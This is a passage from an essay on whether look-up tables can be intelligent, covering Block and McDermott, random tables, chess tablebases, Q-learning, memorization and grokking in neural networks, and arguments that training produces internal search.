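Another objection is that the conversion replaces thoughts with mere dispositions to reply. McDermott agrees with this description but does not accept the objection. Philosophers rejected behaviourism partly because they could not translate statements about beliefs into statements about behaviour without mentioning other mental states. McDermott argues that a complete translation exists for a one-hour conversation with a finite set of possible remarks, although it is absurdly long. For example, after the smaller machine has received two digits, "it has seen an odd number of 1s" means that the history is 01 or 10, and that the machine will next report "even" if it receives a 1 and "odd" if it receives a 0.

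Block could use the same machine to answer McDermott's question in a way less favourable to McDermott. Writing the loop out three times and adding branches removes none of the original calculations. They are removed in step 3, where a programmer could replace them with stored reports one entry at a time. After six of the fourteen replacements, the program would look up some of its reports and calculate the others. Block could say that the machine loses a little of its processing with each replacement and has none left at the end. He would not need to name the replacement at which the whole program became unintelligent, just as nobody needs to say which lost hair makes a man bald.

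The fact that the program's abilities stay the same would rule this out only if intelligence depended on abilities alone, which is the view Block is attacking. Someone can therefore agree with McDermott about the model and still agree with Block about the table. But McDermott does establish that a table need not be a collection of canned lines written by people. Its entries could preserve all the results of an intelligent program's work.

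He also makes a separate argument about the tree version of the table. A tree shows which state follows which, but not how a machine gets from one to the next. Any digital computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so a large enough tree could describe its behaviour too. The computer's states might contain records of Aunt Bertha's beliefs, or the changing parameters of a neural network. This is a good reason not to call a machine trivial just because a tree describes it. But a machine that calculates its next state from such data is not a look-up table in the strict sense, so the argument does not show that the table itself is non-trivial.

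A different kind of table, between the model and Block's machine, uses a system's whole present state to look up its next state. In the mailing-list post *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, Lee Corbin (2008) imagines such a table for the Game of Life, in which simple local rules determine which cells on a grid switch on or off at each step. On a grid of a trillion by a trillion cells, the machine would treat the pattern of all 10^24 cells as an address and find the next pattern stored there. For the odd-or-even machine, this kind of table needs four entries, one for each combination of memory bit and digit, and they work for a run of any length.

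Corbin's table passes through all the states of the original system in the same order, without calculating any of them. He thinks this would not be conscious activity even if the states were those of a human brain. Someone who thinks the sequence of states is what matters could disagree with him and still hold that Block's table, which stores only replies, has no mind. At least two changes might therefore affect whether a machine has a mind, since it could stop calculating its states or stop having them.

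### Drawing a table at random

A table could also come about by chance, with no authors and no model. Suppose it has I possible inputs, which for a system with memory means I input histories, and O possible outputs for each. If a random process fills every entry independently and gives each output the same chance, the probability that the table matches a given system on all inputs is

(1/O) × (1/O) × ... × (1/O) = O^(−I).

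For the table with 14 entries and two possible reports, this probability is 2^(−14), or 1 in 16,384. The table of 20 next turns for the five-town map has four possible answers per entry, so its probability is 4^(−20), or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

The probability is far smaller for conversation. Yudkowsky's exchange in Basic English needs about 8.7 × 10^292 entries when the index leaves out the table's own remarks. There are 850^10, or about 2 × 10^29, possible ten-word replies, so the chance of matching one particular person's reply in every entry is about 1 in 10^(2.6 × 10^294). Many different tables could pass a Turing test, since the replies only have to be sensible. But even if half of all ten-word strings were sensible replies to any given remark, the chance would be only about 1 in 10^(2.6 × 10^292).

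A probability of 4^(−20) corresponds to a description length of 40 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to write out the table of next turns. Picking one table from the collection of all possible tables therefore takes as much information as writing it entry by entry, unless the table has a shorter description.

McDermott allows a table that comes about by chance, perhaps as part of the Big Bang, because nobody had to act out the conversations. Such a table could even be up to date. He points out that human authors might take so many thousands or millions of years to write one that the person it imitates would never have heard of agriculture. But chance could equally produce a table that proved or refuted every mathematical conjecture that interests people, or one that wrote symphonies in the style of Mozart. Nearly all the possible tables would print gibberish. If somebody found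 one that conversed well, no one could inspect more than a tiny fraction of it to confirm that it was a table.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky uses this improbability to argue about zombies, which in philosophy are imagined beings that behave like people but have no conscious experience. A human body controlled by a look-up table might seem to be a zombie, since it would talk about its inner life and write philosophy papers on consciousness. Yudkowsky asks why it would do this. Very few possible tables would produce such papers, and he thinks anyone who supposes that the body contains one of them should explain why that table was chosen.

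If somebody computed the table from a specification of a human brain, the brain's conscious algorithm explains the table's output. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which can also produce speech about consciousness. Because there is a person on the other end of the line, nobody concludes that the phone is conscious or that no consciousness is involved.

A philosopher might answer that a quantum device generated the table randomly. Yudkowsky thinks this amounts to filling a bin with all possible tables and then taking out one that matches a human being. If the procedure for choosing the table is designed to find a match, he thinks the procedure is probably conscious. The table would then pass on what a conscious process produced, as a phone does, but less directly.

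Even someone who doubts that the procedure must be conscious can still accept part of this argument. To find the right table, the procedure has to tell a good reply from a bad one for every input history. It could compare the replies with those in another table, but then the same question arises about how that table was made. Otherwise it needs a method for producing or judging replies, and that method does the computation that the look-up machine appeared to avoid.

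Yudkowsky says that the table's origin matters, though he acknowledges that philosophers can normally stipulate anything in a thought experiment. Einstein, for example, could imagine riding on a beam of light without explaining how he got there. Yudkowsky then considers a philosopher who insists that someone reached into a bin of tables and took out the right one by pure chance. He replies that the philosopher's own specification now picks out the table. The philosopher is conscious, and so are the readers, whose brains fill in what the table would say when asked about its inner life.

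This reply explains how people come to discuss one particular table out of so many. It does not answer the philosopher's question of whether that table would be conscious if the lucky draw had happened. A conscious person invented the story, but within the story the table comes from chance and not from anyone's consciousness.

Yudkowsky thinks a table produced by pure chance would not be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. But if he is right, something could behave like a human without being conscious, although this is extremely unlikely. His argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about evidence than as a claim about possibility. Anyone who met a table that talked about its experiences would have excellent reason to look for a conscious being somewhere in its history.

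The lucky table could have exactly the same entries as one converted from a model of Aunt Bertha. Block would call both unintelligent, because both answer by looking up entries. Yudkowsky denies that either table is itself conscious, but he thinks only the converted one has a conscious source. McDermott is less consistent. He disqualifies any table that actors wrote, whatever its entries. Yet he also argues that if a table passes the test, one cannot dismiss the possibility that it is a converted version of a respectable model of a mind, and that argument depends on the table's entries rather than its origin.

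Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who expect a powerful artificial intelligence to be moral no matter how its builders arrive at the design. Designs that lead to moral behaviour are a small part of all possible designs, so he asks what would select one. Training is one way to select a design, but the builders of some tables use a method that needs no examples.

### Working backwards from the end of a game

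Chess players and chess programs use real tables called endgame tablebases. A tablebase covers all positions with a certain small number of pieces, counting the kings. For each position, it records whether the player to move will win, lose or draw if both sides play perfectly, and usually how far away the win is. Building a tablebase requires no information except the rules of chess.

A simpler game shows how the method works. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If no counters remain, the player to move has already lost. One and two are wins because the player to move can take all the counters. Three is a loss because every move leaves the opponent with one or two. Four and five are wins because the player can leave three, and six is a loss because every move leaves four or five. Each entry follows from entries already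 in the table, so filling it in doesn't require looking ahead to the end of the game.

For chess, a program begins by marking every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks as a win every position from which the player can move to a position lost for the opponent. If all of a player's moves lead to positions won for the opponent, it marks the position as a loss. The program repeats these steps, moving further back from checkmate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

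A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables before it can build the larger ones. Pawns also affect the order, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece. According to *Op1* (2025), an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, the builders have to finish the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, then two, and so on.

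The largest complete tablebases cover seven pieces. Bojun Guo finished a set in 2018, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It contains 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes. The computation took five months on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of working memory. In the longest of these endings, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each player, before the winner makes a decisive capture.

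With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess now offers a partial table, by Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas, that covers about 5.0 × 10^14 of them and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). It includes only positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, and it omits a few very one-sided endings. Neither of these pawns can promote until there is a capture, so the builders could leave out most of the endings that a full table would require. The partial table covers 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in play.

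Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". A post in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* estimates that they would need one or two petabytes. The starting position has 32 pieces, so a table for the whole of chess is far from feasible.

Tablebases avoid the enormous growth of conversation tables because a chess position contains nearly everything that matters about the game so far. A tablebase therefore needs only one entry for each position, however many sequences of moves could have led there. One small exception is the right to castle, which depends on whether the king and rook have moved before. The tables leave this right out. Another is the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which sometimes matters because a player can claim a draw after fifty such moves by each side.

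The contents of the table are also highly structured. The seven-piece files use only about 0.35 bits per position, while recording each win, draw or loss separately would take about 1.6 bits if the three were equally common and followed no pattern. The rules of chess and the program that works backwards from checkmate would be a much shorter description of the table, but anyone who had only these would have to repeat the five months of computing.

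A program that plays from a tablebase is not quite a look-up table, because it does an internal search one move deep. The tablebase stores the value of each position, not the move to play, so the program generates all the legal moves, looks up the position each one leads to, and picks the best. A programmer could remove this search by storing one best move for every position. The new table would play equally well and fully satisfy the definition.

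Neither table copies a human player. The builders of a tablebase did not think of its moves, and often nobody else had either. Lichess gives the example of a 1976 ending between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, which was drawn although the tablebase shows a win for White. Block's programmers had to think of every pun themselves, whereas a tablebase's moves come from an exhaustive search that was finished before anyone looked up a position.

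Block could still use the tablebase to support his view. The story of Jones could not show that looking up an answer is unintelligent when there is nobody to copy. A tablebase plays better than any grandmaster without copying any of them, yet few people would say that a disk full of stored results thinks about chess. But the example is narrower than the one Block needs, because people already accept that a machine can play perfect chess without having thought or reason in general.

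The method does not carry over easily to conversation, even with unlimited storage. Working backwards requires a rule that gives the value of each final position. Chess has one because its rules define checkmate exactly, but McDermott points out that in a Turing test, the judge decides the result after the conversation ends, and nobody can predict the decision. To fill a conversation table backwards, a programmer would first need to know which finished conversations would convince a judge. That might require a model of the judge, though not of Aunt Bertha.

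## When training stores answers instead of a procedure

Working backwards from checkmate requires the rules of chess. Training can fill in the same kind of table without rules, because a learning algorithm needs only examples or the results of its own trials. In the simplest case, the trained system is a table. A neural network has no entries to fill in, but training can make it memorize, which means storing the answers to individual examples instead of a rule that produces them. In both cases, the system's behaviour on other inputs depends on how much of the domain the training covered.

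### Filling a table by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that it collects more reward. Q-learning does this with a table. The table has one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of a state s and an action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. After each action, the algorithm changes one entry:

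new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, u) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the action led to, and the maximum is over all the actions u available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, u) is a new estimate of what the action is worth. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards this estimate.

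On the five-town map, the state is the driver's present town and destination, the action is the next road, and the reward is minus the length of that road. Every mile counts equally, so γ is 1. Suppose the driver is going to E, and the best entry for town D is already correct at −3. The driver takes the 5-mile road from B to D. If the entry for that road starts at 0 and α is 1/2, it changes to 0 + 1/2 × (−5 − 3 − 0) = −4. Further trips along the road change it to −6, −7 and −7.5. It approaches −8, which is minus the distance in miles from B to E.

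The whole map needs 48 entries, one for each combination of a road out of a town and a destination. Once the values are accurate, a programmer can store the best road for each starting town and destination and discard the values, as with a tablebase. This produces the complete table of 20 next turns, even though the learning algorithm never had the map.

*A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) gives the conditions that guarantee the entries converge to the correct values. For each entry, the learning rates must add up to infinity, so that they can correct any starting value. Their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the rates shrink fast enough for random variation in the rewards to average out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. The system must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which in practice means many times.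 According to *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021), it doesn't matter how the system comes to visit the states, as long as it covers them all well enough.

The table needs this coverage because its entries are independent. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* explain that an update changes only the entry for the sampled state and action. A thousand trips from A to E don't change the entries for getting from A to D, although the best route is the same apart from the last road. If the state also includes which roads are closed, there are 64 times as many states, and the system has to learn each one separately.

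### How much of the table the data can fill

If training draws N examples uniformly and independently from M possible inputs, each draw misses a particular input with probability 1 − 1/M, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. This is also the expected share of inputs that never appear in training. For large M, it is very close to e^(−N/M).

With the 20 pairs of towns, 20 draws leave about seven pairs (36%) unseen, and 60 draws leave about one. Larger domains are much harder to cover. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^12 three-word inputs, and a billion examples leave about 99.9% of them unseen. Leaving only one unseen on average would take about M ln M draws, where M is the number of possible inputs. Here that is 2.8 × 10^13 draws, or about 28 per possible input.

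Some inputs are much more common than others, so a table can be more useful than its coverage suggests. Suppose that 90% of inputs come from a thousand common phrases and the rest are spread over all the three-word combinations. A billion examples would cover all the common phrases. The table would have entries for only about one in 10,000 possible inputs, but it would answer about 90% of the inputs it received.

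Engineers usually check for gaps by setting aside some examples and testing the trained system on them. If the route table has entries for 12 of the 20 pairs and guesses among the four other towns for the rest, it gets two of the remaining eight right on average. The rule "move one step along the line towards the destination" gets all eight right. But the learning algorithm uses only the 12 training examples, on which the table and the rule score the same, so the test makes a table a less likely outcome only if the engineers act on the result, for example by choosing a different system or changing the training. Training itself also makes a table less likely when examples hardly ever repeat, because each new example tests the system on an unseen input and a stored answer is rarely useful again.

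A system that acts in the world helps to create its own inputs. Suppose a table is made from the examples of an expert driver who always follows the best route. It has no entries for towns off that route, and one wrong turn could lead to such a town. In a conversation, a strange reply can prompt a remark that nobody made in the training data. If each step independently has a 99% chance of reaching a state with an entry, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a gap is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In practice the steps are not independent, because a bad guess at one gap tends to lead to an unusual state, where another gap is more likely.

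Every table built from the data has these problems. A heuristic that covers the unseen inputs would avoid them, and so would internal search, so the problems do not determine what would do better than a table.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Unlike a Q-table, a neural network uses the same parameters for every input. Changing a parameter to correct one answer usually changes many others, so one might expect a network to have trouble memorizing arbitrary answers.

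Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image-recognition networks could memorise random labels. One of their datasets, CIFAR10, contains 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a randomly chosen class and trained the networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. A network with 1,649,402 parameters learned to give the assigned random label for 100% of the training images. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but it classified 85.75% of new images correctly.

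The network had more than enough parameters to store the random labels. Each label contains log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 take up about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter. A larger network reached 95.20% accuracy on about a million images from another dataset, ImageNet, with labels chosen at random from 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones, and the networks also memorized labels for images made of random noise.

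The same training method can therefore produce memorization or a useful rule, depending on the data, and a perfect training score does not reveal which. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for learning theory. The classical explanation of generalization was that the learning algorithm could choose only among fairly simple functions. If that were true of these networks, they should have failed to fit random labels.

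When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks apparently learned what pattern there was and memorized the exceptions. Regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, did not reliably prevent memorization. With regularization, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels, although one of the CIFAR10 networks could no longer fit them.

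Even a network trained entirely on random labels may do more than store answers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new images. This would be hard to explain if the networks had stored only a list of labels, so they must have learned something about the images themselves. In other cases the earlier training hurt performance on the new images, because the later layers had become too specialized.

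### How many bits a network can store

Memorization is difficult to measure on ordinary text because a language model that completes "2^100 =" correctly may have stored the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this difficulty by using random data, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text a language model reads, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. At 11 bits per token, a sequence contained 704 bits. To measure how much a model had memorized, they calculated how many fewer bits the data would take to write down with the model's help.

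Morris and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used for language models, with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones. A model with 6.86 million parameters could memorize about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best parameter values.

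Other experiments have given lower figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained transformers on invented facts of the same form as "the capital of France is Paris" and looked for the smallest network that could recall them all. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that succeeded had about 321,000 parameters, so it stored about 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues note that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had also found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact was repeated 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit with 100 repetitions. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers learning random labels.

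Basareh and colleagues argue that language models may hold much more than such estimates imply. In their experiments, the layers that process the input grew much more slowly than the number of facts. At the largest size, these layers had only 4,617 parameters, about 1% of the total. The rest were in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each entity and relation and so had to grow with the number of entities. When they counted all the parameters, storage levelled off at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, so the experiments give little support for a much larger total capacity.

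The disagreement makes almost no difference for a complete conversation table. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10^12 bits, while the table for Yudkowsky's twenty short remarks has about 8.7 × 10^292 entries. By Shieber's method, the network could cover about 2.5 seconds of conversation if each possible conversation took up a single bit, and ten times the capacity would add only 0.2 seconds.

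Large language models cannot even store all their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorize 3.6 gigabytes. If the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still take up 700 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and became better at predicting new text. They suggest this may be because a model without enough room for each example has to share information between examples, which leads to generalization. When the deduplicated datasets were large enough, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

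A model can still memorize some long texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's 70-billion-parameter models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appear to have memorized most of several books and all of some. Memorization was much lower for other books and in smaller models. Storing a few books need not use much of such a model's capacity. At Shieber's rate of one bit per character, a novel of 500,000 characters contains 500,000 bits. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model this large, 70 billion parameters could store about half a million such novels.

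### From memorized answers to a rule

A network can also memorize its examples first and learn a rule later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on part of a table and tested whether it could fill in the rest. One table was for division modulo 97, in which whole numbers start again from 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could not use the digits.

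Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the table. It answered nearly all of these examples correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps, but improved very little on the other half until about 100,000 steps. After almost a million steps, it was nearly perfect on both. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the parameters of a similar network to find out what had changed. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The procedure it eventually used resembles turning the hand of a clock:

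1. Represent each of the two numbers, a and b, as a rotation around a circle.
2. Combine the rotations, using trigonometric identities, to represent a + b.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.
4. Add up the scores for five different values of k, so that the correct answer stands out clearly from the others.

This is a rule that covers every pair. It scores all 113 answers with one fixed calculation, without using plans or a represented goal, so the network has not become an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

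To track how the rule developed, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies (the values of k) from the network's output and measured how well the rest performed on the training data. They also measured how well the five frequencies performed alone. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized answers and the rule played no part. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rule gradually took over on the training examples, although performance on new pairs stayed poor. The memorized answers then faded, and by about pass 14,000 the network had generalized. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly, well after the rule had formed, because the remains of the memorized answers had been interfering with it.

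Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero. The rule needed smaller parameters than the memorized answers, so weight decay pushed the network towards the rule once it had formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory of this competition by Vikrant Varma and colleagues. Memorizing more examples requires larger parameters, while a rule needs parameters of about the same size however many examples it covers. Beyond some number of examples, memorizing therefore requires larger parameters than the rule. The theory also predicts the reverse change, called ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing when its training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction. The comparison is similar to the one between the route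 planner and its table, where the planner was shorter only on a large map, although parameter size is not the same as description length.

Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularization, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Networks also do not always have to memorize before they generalize. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked. But when networks had to tell whether a few digits in a longer string contained an odd number of 1s, accuracy on new strings rose together with accuracy on the training data.

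Song and Ye treat the outcome as a race between memorizing and learning the rule. They trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo various primes and recorded how long each took to answer new examples correctly. They also measured how long transformers of the same size took to memorize the same number of random labels. Larger networks did both faster, but memorization sped up more. Small networks therefore learned the rule without delay, while larger ones tended to memorize first. The size at which the two times were equal was a good guide to the size at which grokking began, although grokking began in networks about 32% smaller.

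Some of the networks that learned the rule at once had more than enough capacity to memorize the training data, which complicates Morris and colleagues' suggestion that models generalize because they run out of capacity. Limited capacity may still matter for ordinary text, which is full of details that no short rule predicts. In modular division, though, every example follows one rule, and a network may learn it before it has finished memorizing the examples.

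It is less clear how far these results apply to large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a similar delay in a language model learning to predict text. The model kept changing internally after its training score levelled off, and the paper interprets these changes as a move towards encoding what different examples have in common. The paper's term for this, "smarter memorization", suggests a gradual change in how the model stores information more than a clean switch from stored answers to a rule.

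### When a trained table can last

Networks that memorize their training examples do not always go on to learn the rule behind them. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on x^3 + xy^2 + y modulo 97 within the training time allowed, even when the training data included 95% of the table. The missing entries followed from a short formula, but the networks effectively memorized the examples. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network with 10.63 million parameters was trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It was about 98% accurate on the kinds of sums in its training data but got none of 40 held-out problems right. More training might have changed either result.

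In a small domain, training can cover every possible input, which leaves no unseen examples for testing. A memorized table and a rule then always give the same answers, so no test of those answers can tell them apart. The full table for division modulo 97, for example, has 9,312 entries and contains about 61,000 bits. Even at Song and Ye's low estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, a network with about 78,000 parameters could store it. Power and colleagues' transformer had about 400,000 parameters, not counting its embeddings, so it had room for the table. Whether a network stores such a table or learns the rule depends on the training method and on how hard the rule is to find.

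Tables can also last as parts of larger systems. A language model's embedding table is a look-up table in the strict sense, since it stores one list of numbers for each token, which the model retrieves whenever the token appears. Many facts, such as the names of countries' capitals, also have to be stored one by one because nothing else the model has learned implies them.

Other facts do follow from each other. If Anna is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Anna's. Basareh and colleagues found that networks needed fewer parameters to recall datasets with regularities like this than to recall random facts, but only when they tuned the training thoroughly. When they adjusted only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the structured facts needed as many parameters as the random ones, so how much a network memorizes depends partly on how well its engineers train it.

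A system with such tables inside it is not itself a look-up table. A language model that has memorized a novel can respond to many differently worded requests for the same passage without storing a copy for each wording, as a strict look-up table would have to.

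## Why training is expected to produce internal search

The network that learned modular addition ended up with a fixed rule. Some researchers expect that training on harder and more varied tasks will produce internal search instead. One argument for this, from a short exchange on the internet forum LessWrong, is based on the question of how anyone could obtain the look-up table.

### The question of origin

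*Thoughts on dangerous learned optimization* (Barnett, 2022) distinguishes two things people call optimization. A system may pursue a goal in the outside world, as a person does, or it may run a search as one part of a task, such as finding the largest number in a list. Barnett thinks systems trained to predict text are likely to run such searches, and he doubts that this is dangerous. He adds that the difference between an optimizer and a system that only behaves like one matters for new inputs, because the optimizer will keep optimizing while the other system may fail.

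A reader replied in the comments that such a non-optimizing system is easier to talk about than to imagine. One example is a giant look-up table that gives the same outputs as a human on the data it actually receives. The reader thought this table would be "super-universally vast", but considered its size less important than the question "how did this thing get made", since we can't simply assume it exists. The reader suggested that any practical method of matching a powerful optimizer on a dataset would produce something that was also a powerful optimizer in many other domains, rather than a system that picks its responses to new inputs at random.

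The remark about size applies to a complete table, but the reader describes a table that covers only the data. A table of one person's responses to everything they ever see and hear would be no longer than a full record of their life. But anyone making it in advance has to know which inputs will arrive. Otherwise, the table has to cover every input that might arrive, which makes it as vast as the reader says. Even a maker who knows the inputs needs a source for the answers, so we still have to explain where a small table's answers come from.

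The reader attributes the argument to Yudkowsky, but only as an interpretation of remarks scattered through several long conversations that appeared in late 2021, the first with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky's essays support parts of it. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* he traces a table that behaves like a brain back to a conscious process, though he denies that the table itself is conscious. Similar reasoning about optimization suggests that an optimizer helped to make any table that behaves like an optimizer, unless the table arose by pure chance. But that optimizer could be a learning algorithm or a team of programmers, and the finished table could still contain no optimizer. The reader makes the stronger claim that the product contains an optimizer, in addition to having been made with the help of one.

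In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Yudkowsky writes that developers cannot all retreat to solving "safe weak problems". His claim is relevant because the case for internal search is about hard problems. On a map of five towns, a system doesn't need to search, because it can store the next turn for all 20 pairs of current town and destination.

### The argument in steps

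To get from an optimizer in the table's history to an optimizer in the product, one needs an argument about what training can find:

1. A complete table of good answers to varied, difficult tasks is too large to build, and a table on the data has no answers for the inputs it lacks.
2. If training produces a system that does well across such tasks, the system must be far more compact than a table.
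3. A compact system can do well on many different hard tasks only by reusing structure that the tasks have in common.
4. Internal search is such a structure, because one procedure for generating and comparing candidates serves many tasks.
5. So training on varied, hard tasks tends to produce internal search.

Steps 1 and 2 are the most secure. The LessWrong post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* supports them by pointing out that a table can mimic any finite set of answers but has to grow with the number of inputs, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. Suppose a network can store 25 million bits and correctly answers a billion different questions about a large road map, where each answer contains two bits of unpredictable information. Storing the answers separately would take two billion bits, so the network must be producing them some other way.

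Step 2 is conditional, however, because training may fail to produce a system that does well on new inputs, as it did with the formulas that Power and colleagues' networks never learned. It may also be able to produce only a table. Hubinger and colleagues note that a tabular model, which learns each output independently, can never become an optimizer. The Q-learning table for the five towns is one such model. The argument therefore applies to systems, such as neural networks, that can represent many kinds of procedure.

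Most of the dispute is about the move from step 4 to step 5. Search is one way to exploit what tasks have in common, but step 5 follows only if training favours search over the alternatives. Even then, the search might be useful for only one kind of task, just as a route planner searches but cannot play chess. The reader's conclusion, that the result would be a powerful optimizer in many other domains, also requires training tasks varied enough to make a general search worthwhile.

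### Compression

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger compares two models that give the same results in training, one that searches and one that uses a collection of heuristics. Both get the same score, so which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Training must have some such bias, because if it picked at random among all the functions that fit its examples, the resulting systems would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues' image classifier did far better than that when trained on true labels. The reader's remark about random responses is therefore fair, at least for inputs that resemble the training data, but we can't infer from it what the bias favours.

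Hubinger and colleagues argue that training generally favours simplicity. Engineers may penalize large parameters, as with weight decay. Some network designs fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones, even without a penalty. A network also has limited room, so it does better if it uses that room economically. The researchers think all of this favours an optimizer, because an optimizer is a highly compressed version of the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it carries out. Training only has to encode a way to search for the policy rather than the policy itself. Their example is chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which have enormous numbers of positions but can be played with one high-level strategy, a search through possible continuations guided by heuristics.

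A search program can be shorter than a stored answer even for a single task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that has to give a path through a maze. If the path passes 10,000 junctions with two possible turns at each, storing the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that searches for a path through any maze might take only a few thousand. A learning algorithm that selects the shortest description could therefore produce a system that solves all mazes after training on only one.

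This works because the system receives the maze as an input. The route planner had to store its map, which made it longer than the table when there were only five towns. An optimizer that can get the important facts from its surroundings needs far less built into it. There must also be some structure to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues write that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from compression at all.

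### Dividing the effort

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument is about the effort of finding good actions rather than the length of a description. They measure this effort in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so choosing one of four turns takes two bits. Guaranteeing a certain level of performance means ruling out the policies that fall short, which takes some minimum number of bits. The learning algorithm can supply these bits by tuning the system's responses during training, or the finished system can supply them by searching while it answers.

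Suppose the system will face N different kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. In their model, training settles on the amount of search

x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], with P − f(x) ≥ 0.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is the total number of bits the learning algorithm supplies, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits the finished system supplies by its own search in each situation.
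- f(x) is the number of bits the learning algorithm must spend to produce a system that can search that well.
- x* is the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

The learning algorithm uses f(x) bits to produce the search, which leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning. It must divide these among the N situations, because a response tuned for one is useless in another. By contrast, x is not divided among the situations, because the system can direct all of its own search at the one it is in.

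The model doesn't specify f, so this example assumes one. Let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose a system without search requires none of them. Any search requires 500 bits to set up, plus 10 bits for each bit of search, so f(x) = 500 + 10x for x > 0. Training can then produce at most 50 bits of search, and at that maximum no bits are left for tuning.

| Number of situations (N) | Bits per situation with tuning only | Bits per situation with as much search as possible |
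|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

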